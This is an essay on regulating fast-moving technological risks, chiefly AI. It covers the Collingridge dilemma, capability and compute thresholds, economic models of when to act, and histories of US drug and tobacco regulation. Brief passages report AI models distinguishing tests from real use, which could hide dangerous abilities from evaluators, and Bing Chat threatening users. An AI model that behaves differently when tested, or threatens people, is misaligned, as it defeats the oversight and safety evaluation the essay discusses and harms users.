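# Anticipatory and reactive regulation of fast-moving technological risks

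## What it means to regulate before harm or after it

Reactive regulation consists of rules that a government makes or enforces in response to harm that has already occurred, while anticipatory regulation consists of rules that it makes or enforces because it expects harm. The choice between them matters most for technologies that change quickly, such as artificial intelligence (AI). A government that waits for harm may find that the technology has changed or that the damage is irreversible, but acting early may burden a useful product to prevent something that would never have happened.

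Most legal instruments fall somewhere between the two and can be placed by what has to go wrong before an official or a court can act. In a liability suit, a claimant seeks compensation for an injury. The prospect of paying makes other manufacturers more careful, but without an injury there is usually no case. A recall comes slightly earlier, when the maker or the regulator finds a defect in goods already on sale and withdraws the rest, often after the defect has harmed a few buyers. Incident reporting obliges firms to tell an authority about accidents and, in some schemes, near misses, so that other firms can learn from them. Inspectors look for breaches of a rule and can close a plant before anyone is harmed, although the rule itself may well date from an accident. Licensing before sale is the most anticipatory, because the seller may not expose anyone to the product until the authority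 accepts evidence that it is safe enough. It also puts the burden of proof on the applicant, whereas in a liability suit the victim carries it.

AI policy already includes a similar range of approaches. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science for governments, distinguishes schemes that start safety measures when new evidence of risk appears from schemes that require developers to give evidence of safety before releasing a model.

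Anticipatory governance is broader than anticipatory regulation, which must turn predictions into enforceable rules. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study that polled experts on European AI policy, follows David Guston in defining anticipatory governance as the capacity of institutions to manage emerging technologies while intervention can still work. This includes non-binding horizon scanning and scenario exercises.

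### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of why timing is hard in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his argument that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that the harm exists or is coming and can still change the technology to avoid it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

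Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today these effects are well known, but changing cars and their use is slow. Croy attributes this to interdependence: changing a mature technology means changing many others that have developed around it. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, gives more weight to politics, arguing that by the time the harm is clear, the technology has constituencies with an interest in keeping it.

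Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. Collingridge thought better prediction would not resolve the dilemma, because people decide in ignorance early in a technology's life, without usable probabilities. This is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate on forecasts. Collingridge instead proposed corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo.

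Croy's objection to this is hard to answer. Corrigibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires predicting how frequent and how bad the mistakes will be. A person who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring it either. Croy's own answer is that prediction is a matter of degree, since people in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car.

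If that is right, much depends on the particular technology. Parson, a professor of environmental law, reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that the dilemma was more serious for some technologies than for others. Regulators coped well where a new technology did harm through a familiar mechanism, such as the fumes from burning fuel. They also coped well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where knowledge was poor but control was strong. Competent organisations ran a limited number of plants or highly standardised aircraft, engineers built in layers of redundant safeguards, and hardly anyone opposed strictness in principle. Control came later, and met more opposition, where the mechanism of harm first had to be discovered, as with the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Parson also expected trouble with technologies so loosely defined that a rule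 is likely to cover the wrong things, and listed AI among them well before the current generation of models.

In AI policy, a closely related problem is called the "evidence dilemma". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. People who accept this description still disagree about which mistake to fear more. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of proof leads regulators to neglect some risks systematically. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for evidence-based policy delayed regulation and protected the industry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*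 (2025), a Google DeepMind paper about AI with broadly human-level abilities, concedes that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but still rejects a policy of "observe and mitigate" for severe harms. The best reason for that position comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which notes that older high-risk industries became safer by learning from their accidents, and that this stops working if the accident is global or irreversible.

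Speed is a separate difficulty from what people know and what they can still change, because a regulator might know exactly what is coming and still act too late. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses the common term "pacing problem" for the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

### From a forecast to a measure in force

A prediction has to pass through several steps before it affects the world, and Dutch engineers have written these steps down for flood defence. *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) studies the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam between the Wadden Sea and Lake IJssel. The first step is a forecast, a statement with a stated or implied probability about what will happen by some date. In this case, the forecast is that the sea may rise faster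 over the coming century. The second is an indicator, a quantity that people can measure now as a sign of later danger, such as the average yearly rise in sea level at one place over ten years. A threshold is the value of the indicator at which something should change, for instance 10 millimetres a year. A trigger is a rule that requires a named body to take a given action when the threshold is crossed. Without a trigger, nobody has to act. An official then has to accept that the threshold has been crossed and decide on the measure. Finally, the measure has to come into force, which for a dam means that builders have finished raising it.

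Choosing an indicator involves a compromise. In *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019) split an indicator's value into relevance (how closely it tracks the danger) and observability (how well anyone can measure it). A river planner may care most about the once-in-a-century flood, but such floods are too rare to measure. The planner therefore tracks a substitute, such as the level that only the top tenth of yearly peak flows exceed over a 30-year window. A longer window makes the measurement steadier but delays the warning.

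Because measurements are noisy, any threshold will produce some errors. A false alarm is action on a warning that proves unfounded, and a miss is harm that comes without a warning. If regulators act when an indicator S reaches a threshold T, the chance of a false alarm is P(S ≥ T | no danger) and the chance of a miss is P(S < T | danger). Raising T makes false alarms rarer and misses more common. The study of the Afsluitdijk treats the choice of indicator as mostly technical but the choice of T as partly political, because acting and not acting burden different groups.

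Unlike a forecast of a date ("by 2029"), a tripwire doesn't require anyone to predict when a threshold will be crossed. This is a large practical advantage in AI, where dates are so uncertain. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. They also point out that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations failed to allow for the symptomless spread of COVID-19. They see a partial solution in if-then commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to take a specified measure if a model reaches a specified capability, whenever that happens.

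Mengesha and colleagues warn that parties can disagree about where a tripwire lies or whether a model has crossed it, and that outsiders have no reliable way to check. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows its proposals from bank regulation, adds that a fixed threshold encourages firms to find ways around it.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds: 10^25 FLOP, above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and 10^26 FLOP, the reporting level in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked. The measure is strong on observability because a developer can estimate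 the total before training starts, so the warning can come before the model exists. It is weaker on relevance. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. These include letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer, which a count of training operations leaves out.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Developers usually use tests to judge whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading AI companies, have each published a framework that calls for stronger security and tighter controls on release when a model crosses such a threshold. Capability is more closely tied to the danger than compute is, but it is harder to measure. Testing also can't begin until at least an early version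 of the model exists. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release could miss a dangerous ability.

### Lead time and response time

Lead time is the time between the crossing of a threshold and the harm it warns of. Response time is the time an institution needs to confirm the crossing, decide, and put a measure into effect. Anticipatory regulation succeeds only if the response time is shorter than the lead time. Raso and colleagues make the same point in their engineering paper on monitoring systems, writing that noticing a change and adapting to it "should not be slower than the change itself".

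Authorities can act late because information reaches them slowly or because they respond to it slowly. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, proposes measuring these two delays separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a reactive defence as detection followed by containment and intervention, and notes that some pathways to harm may run their course before any response is possible. In those cases, the restriction has to be in place beforehand.

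If an indicator doubles every d months and danger lies at k times the warning level, the lead time is d × log₂ k months, which is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the warning level and the danger level.

In a hypothetical case, an indicator doubles every 4 months and danger begins at 8 times the warning level. The lead time is three doublings, or 12 months. The regulator needs 2 months to confirm that the indicator has crossed the warning level and 9 months to write and adopt a rule, and companies need 4 months to comply. The response time is therefore 15 months, so companies comply 3 months after the danger begins.

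Suppose instead that the legislature has granted the regulator a pre-authorised power, which is legal authority, given before any crisis, to take a stated action once a stated condition holds. An order under that power takes 1 month and replaces the 9 months of rulemaking. Confirmation and compliance take as long as before, so the total is 7 months and the measure takes effect with 5 months to spare. But if the doubling time falls to 2 months, the same three doublings take only 6 months, and the measure takes effect a month late even though the regulator acts as quickly as before.

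In that last case, a tripwire still requires some forecasting. Whoever sets the threshold doesn't need to predict when it will be crossed, but does have to assume how fast the indicator will rise afterwards and at what level the danger begins. If the danger began at 4 times the warning level instead of 8, the original 12 months between warning and danger would shrink to 8. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* offers a partial answer, an index that tracks how fast AI capabilities are advancing, so that safeguards can be tightened during a surge.

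A rule may also take longer than nine months. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) gives examples of AI provisions in US federal legislation that took 435, 445 and 664 days from proposal to enactment, or roughly 14 to 22 months. One of them dealt with a fairly uncontroversial subject, AI training for government procurement staff. The comparison is loose, because passing a statute is a different process from making a rule under existing powers, but a regulator without those powers has to wait for a statute first.

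A regulator that cannot respond faster can gain lead time by setting the warning level lower, but each halving of the level adds only one doubling time. With a doubling time of 2 months, the 7-month response would need a warning at about 1/11 of the danger level, and the 15-month response at about 1/181. At 1/181, many harmless systems would probably trigger the warning too.

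## Economic models of when to act on a forecast

Economists can work out how many false alarms are worth accepting to get an earlier warning. They start from a more basic choice between making people pay for harm afterwards and setting rules for their behavior in advance.

### Liability or regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability and regulation as ways of controlling accident risk. He named four factors that determine which works better: whether the government or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all of the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run. In the working paper that preceded the article, Shavell (1983) concluded that liability suits the typical accidents that courts already handle, while activities that pose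 serious health or environmental hazards call for direct constraints. His four factors also apply to AI, though he was not writing about it.

Liability usually works well when a firm knows its own processes better than any official does, because the firm can find the cheapest precaution and will do so if it expects to pay for the damage. AI developers know their models better than a government agency does, but nobody has experience of a catastrophe caused by AI, and the threat of a suit can discourage a firm from investigating the danger. Casper and colleagues cite common legal advice that companies should not put dangers in writing, because a claimant's lawyer may use the document in court. Developers' better knowledge is therefore a weaker reason to rely on liability than it seems, and it is also a reason to require them to test their models and disclose the results.

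Companies' limited ability to pay for the harm they cause is a strong reason to prefer regulation to liability. Suppose a company with assets of $20 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $0.2 billion. It would turn down a $1 billion precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution is worth $5 billion to society. Insurance narrows this gap only as far as insurers' funds reach, and liability can't address human extinction because no one would be left to sue.

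Developers might also avoid being sued. If a criminal uses a model to help make a pathogen, the victims have to show which model was used and that the developer's carelessness contributed. If the harm is spread over millions of people and is small for each, perhaps none of them will think it worthwhile to sue.

Lower administrative cost is the best argument for liability. A regulator has to supervise every firm every year, while courts act only after someone is hurt. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 chapter published by the US National Academies, suggests for this reason that liability may be the better tool for very unlikely events. It also lists firms' inability to pay damages as a reason to regulate. The saving is probably small for frontier AI, because only a few companies train the most capable models.

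In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) found that using liability and regulation together is generally best. Regulation alone falls short because regulators lack knowledge, and liability alone also falls short. But the case for regulating before harm occurs does not settle how sure a regulator should be before acting on a particular warning.

### The break-even probability

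Suppose a warning suggests that a new technology could cause a loss of $50 billion. If the regulator acts now, the measure costs $2 billion whether or not the danger is real, and it prevents 60% of the loss. If the regulator waits for proof, it spends the $2 billion only if the danger is real, but by then the measure prevents only 10% of the loss. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. The expected costs, in billions, are:

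- acting now: 2 + p × (40% of 50) = 2 + 20p
- waiting for proof: p × (2 + 90% of 50) = 47p

Acting now and waiting cost the same when 27p = 2, so acting now is cheaper when p is above about 7.4%. At 5%, acting costs 3 and waiting costs 2.35, so the regulator should wait. At 20%, acting costs 6 and waiting costs 9.4.

More generally, if the measure costs C, the loss is L, and early and late action prevent shares e and w of it, the break-even probability is

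p* = C / (C + (e − w) × L).

The size of the loss matters only in combination with e − w, the extra share of the loss that early action prevents, so even a huge loss is no reason to act early if acting later would prevent just as much of it.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 7.4% |
| Waiting prevents 50% of the loss instead of 10% | 28.6% |
| The measure costs $20 billion instead of $2 billion | 44.4% |
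| The loss is $500 billion instead of $50 billion | 0.8% |
| Early action prevents 10% of the loss, the same as waiting | 100% |

In the original example, it makes sense to act on a warning that is probably wrong, because 7.4% is far below the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually apply.

In practice a regulator observes an indicator rather than p itself, and has to pick a threshold for acting on it. Take 100 technologies, of which 10 are dangerous, and suppose each dangerous one fits the example above. A strict threshold catches 5 of the 10 and raises a false alarm on 5% of the 90 harmless ones, or 4.5 on average. A looser threshold catches 9 of the 10 but raises a false alarm on 30% of the harmless ones, or 27. A danger caught early costs 22 (the measure plus the loss it fails to prevent), a missed one costs 47, and a false alarm costs 2. The strict threshold then costs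 354 in total and the looser one 299, so the looser one is better even though three out of four of its alarms are false.

If the measure costs $10 billion instead, the strict threshold becomes the cheaper one, at $470 billion compared with $595 billion for the looser one. Loosening the threshold adds 4 correct alarms and 22.5 false ones, so an additional alarm has about a 15% chance of being right. That is above the break-even probability for the $2 billion measure (7.4%) but below the one for the $10 billion measure (28.6%). These totals include the money spent on false alarms but not any effect those alarms have on whether people believe the next warning.

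### Option value

In that example, the regulator who waits learns nothing until the proof arrives, and by then it is mostly too late. Waiting looks better if useful information arrives in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, working separately the same year, showed why such information matters for irreversible decisions. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

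Arrow and Fisher were thinking about the development of wild land. Suppose building in a valley today is worth 12. Left wild, the valley is worth 20 if it holds a rare species and nothing if it doesn't, with even odds, so 10 on average. A planner who has to decide today should build. Now suppose the planner can wait a year to find out whether the species is there, and that building a year late is worth 10. The planner keeps the valley wild if the species is there and builds if it isn't, which is worth 15 on average. Waiting is then better than building today, even for a planner who isn't risk-averse.

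The gain can be stated in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) showed how they are related. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the planner has left the valley alone, which here is 15 − 10 = 5. The option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made standard in investment theory is the net value of leaving the valley alone when the planner can learn, which is 15 − 12 = 3.

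Irreversibility can be a reason for caution about AI, but also for holding off on regulation. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall the copies, so there is value in waiting and testing first. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy, as well as its benefits, may be irreversible, as when a firm has to buy equipment that has only one use. Similarly, if a rule drives an industry abroad, repealing it may not bring the industry back.

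Delay can also do lasting harm. A government that postpones emission cuts while it studies the climate is making an irreversible choice, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a small model in which a planner can cut emissions now or wait for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to them. Waiting saves money in proportion to how much the new estimate narrows the uncertainty, but late cuts can carry a penalty. Waiting can be the better choice when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better when learning is slow and the climate may soon pass a tipping point.

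Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes information arrives over time, whether or not anyone builds. This assumption turned out to matter a great deal for AI, because if people can learn what a technology does only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

The best-known economic model of how fast to adopt a technology like AI comes from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024). It assumes that people learn about the technology's risks as time passes. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. With some probability, the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". If that happens, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. The damage is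 proportional to the quality of the new technology, since a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

As long as no disaster happens, society grows more optimistic. If μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the model's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to appear. By that formula, μ is still about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and about 3% after 40.

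A planner should therefore adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage and speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely. In the example, the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back after a disaster, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years.

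When the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly in the model. If the growth rate in the example rises from 2.6% to 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth makes a future disaster worse. It also makes a short delay matter less, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. When the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

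In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this, but an ideal tax would have to differ by sector. They also suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bars high-risk ones until a set date. They prove that some sandbox always improves on leaving firms alone. But a regulator has to know roughly which sectors could do the most damage in order to design a good one.

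Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed the assumption about learning and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so learning requires use. When adoption is reversible, the prospect of learning is always a reason to adopt faster.

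Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm, μ, is below 25%. With learning, the planner drops the technology if it proves harmful, so full adoption is worth 1 − 4μ in the first period plus 0.9 × (1 − μ) in the second. The total is positive if μ is below about 39%. (Gans's draft has a sign error in the general formula for this cut-off, so working from the payoffs is safer.) Between 25% and 39%, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the technology is harmful.

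If adoption can't be reversed, the result depends on what the planner would have done without learning. A planner who would have adopted should slow down, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, while one who would have refused may have reason to adopt a little as an experiment.

The disagreement is largely about how people discover harms, which probably differs from harm to harm. Gans gives the example of schools, where a laboratory test would not reveal how students change their habits once everybody has a chatbot. He is mainly concerned with problems like job losses, misinformation and cyber attacks, and treats catastrophe as a separate worry about more general AI. A controlled test before release can reveal a good deal about whether an AI system helps people make biological weapons, whereas learning this through use could mean learning it from an attack. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits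 that case better. They list learning from early use as a subject for future work, and note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't reverse the scaling later. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success. The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants, and looks for the rule that does best in the worst case. That rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale for each period that the regulator adjusts as new information comes in.

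The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The cap stops firms that want to go further. A firm that stays below it probably has private reasons for caution, and because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, its restraint benefits everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the speed limit is the only rule with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon partway through.

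This is a better argument for adjustable rules than for any particular rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves think, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a lot.

### How much evidence to demand

Politicians and researchers have had much the same argument without equations. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, saying the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of other computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further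 in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), calling it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, nobody can say whether p is above or below 7.4%.

Casper and colleagues, who collected these statements, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers neglect effects that are hard to measure, and companies that regulation would affect fund much of the research. A good record may also be weak evidence of safety where failures are rare and sudden. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

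Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

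The break-even formula supports them on this point. Suppose a reporting duty costs $20 million and prevents 5 percentage points more of the $50 billion loss than waiting would. It pays for itself if the probability of the danger is at least about 0.8%. A pause that cost $50 billion and prevented 60% of the loss, compared with 10% for waiting, would need a probability of about 67%. A single standard of proof would therefore be too strict for the reporting duty or too lax for the pause.

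The case for evidence-based policy is stronger than the slogan suggests. The 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, asks for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned around the time of the veto, counts prediction, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harm. It argues that the science of AI is too immature for the standards of medicine, where policymakers often give priority to randomised trials, and that early choices are hard to reverse. It also recommends transparency rules, reports of adverse events and whistleblower protection, much as Casper and colleagues do.

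This leaves less disagreement than the rhetoric implies, at least about the first steps. Part of what remains is opponents' fear that reporting duties will become the basis for heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work. That seems right, but a company that expects heavier rules will count their burden against the reporting duties too.

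### Objections to the precautionary principle

*The right way to regulate AI*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, describes the precautionary principle as a call to slow down and learn more when an activity could cause irreparable harm, and says the signatories of the 2023 pause letter were following it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that there are risks on every side. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves others without a cure. Taken literally, a strong precautionary principle forbids both approving the drug and withholding it, so it gives no guidance. Sunstein argued that people think it does because they notice some risks and overlook others.

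The harm done by caution can be hard to see. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Nobody can identify the patients who would have received the implants that companies didn't develop.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to an extreme case. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day and supposes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could defeat ageing and raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, an immediate launch lengthens the expected lives of people now alive whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below 97%. When he lets the risk fall as safety research advances, the best delay is less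 than ten years in most cases, and often zero.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the acceptable risk would be about 33%. Bostrom also counts only people who already exist, so his calculation gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic complained that the paper assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems" and that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. The reply was that the paper examines a single ethical view, which may be one part of a more plausible one.

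Sunstein objects to treating either inaction or a ban as automatically safe. His objection still allows precaution against catastrophe, and he proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where the worst outcome is terrible and nobody can assign probabilities. The break-even calculation meets his objection because it counts both the harm from regulating needlessly and the harm from failing to regulate when needed.

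### What the models cannot show

Every model needs inputs from outside it, and for AI some of the most important ones are guesses. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not the Gans of the adoption model), is unusually open about this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan considers a regulator who makes two promises: the monthly risk of losing control of AI will stay below a ceiling, and development will run at most 12 months late, so that a rival can't catch up. Whether the regulator can keep both depends on how productive safety research is.

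In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. Each halving takes about three months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, for a total of 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay extends the time available to 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the delay limit. If productivity is somewhat above that threshold, the company can meet both by doing the safety research first and then developing at the original pace, using its growing computing power to do more safety work at the same time. This policy cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8% and reduces the value customers receive over five years by 13%.

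The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the numbers in their model. They got their 20% chance of disaster by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts.

The models also assume away most of what makes regulation difficult in practice. Their planner wants what is best for society and has the power to enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the speed limit, where to set it and how to check that firms obey. In their model, as in those of Gans and of Acemoglu and Lensman, the planner's decision takes effect at once, but a real regulator needs time to respond. If the response takes longer than the warning allows, early action prevents no more harm than late action,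 and the break-even probability rises to 100%, however large the danger.

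## Case histories of regulators that waited and regulators that acted early

Governments have rarely behaved like the planner in these models. In several well-known cases, someone warned of the harm long before the government acted, and the warning alone was not enough to produce a rule.

### Two drug disasters in the United States

In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally found in antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, because the law didn't require safety tests. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) notes that published studies had already shown that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. Massengill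 began shipping the mixture as "Elixir Sulfanilamide" in early September. The elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard about the deaths on 14 October and sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. More than 97% of the 240 gallons was recovered. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not, so the agency could charge Massengill with misbranding. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it.

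A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had by then been stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's own history. Walter Campbell, the FDA commissioner, was already pressing for a stronger law, and pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had killed and blinded people years earlier. Congress did not act until after the elixir deaths. President Roosevelt signed the new Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the FDA learned of the deaths. The Act required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

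In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell the sedative thalidomide, which was already sold in dozens of countries. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier and had helped investigate elixir sulfanilamide as a graduate student. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*, her colleagues found discrepancies between the German studies and their English translations, and she thought many of the clinical reports read more like testimonials than science. She sent the application back and kept asking for better evidence, even as the company telephoned up to three times a week. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

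Kelsey had not predicted the birth defects, although people often tell this as a story of foresight. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA learned about them at the same time as the public. Kelsey did have reports of nerve damage in long-term users, and she had asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. Most importantly, the law required the company to supply the evidence, so she could refuse an unconvincing application without forecasting any particular harm. She had that power because of the disaster of 1937.

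The FDA's power over new drugs had gaps. Clarke explains in *50 Years Ago* that before 1962, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after filing unless the FDA objected. Kelsey had no proof that thalidomide was dangerous, so she kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The 1938 Act also did little to restrict experimental use. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that Richardson-Merrell had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities.

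As in 1938, a drug reform bill had stalled. Senator Estes Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962 to revive his proposals, and President Kennedy signed the resulting amendments on 10 October. They ended automatic approval and required companies to submit their plans for clinical trials. They also required proof that a drug worked, although thalidomide was an effective sedative. In both 1938 and 1962, Congress moved quickly after a disaster because most of the law was already drafted, and it passed provisions that had little to do with the disaster.

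The tighter rules may have reduced the number of new drugs. Tantibanchachai gives an average of 46.2 approvals of new single drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 in the decade after. Nobody knows how many of the missing drugs would have been useful, or how much other causes contributed to the fall. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* criticizes both laws for entrenching animal testing, even though thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. Tests under the rule that Congress wrote in response to thalidomide might therefore have missed the drug's danger.

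### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Sulfanilamide killed within weeks, and investigators could trace each death to a bottle. Because smoking kills over decades, tobacco companies had time to dispute the evidence. Several studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and by 1954 the American Cancer Society had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Bommasani and colleagues describe how manufacturers confirmed the danger in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The US Surgeon General formally accepted the link to lung cancer in 1964. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line instead of stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones that a bill in South Dakota would have required.

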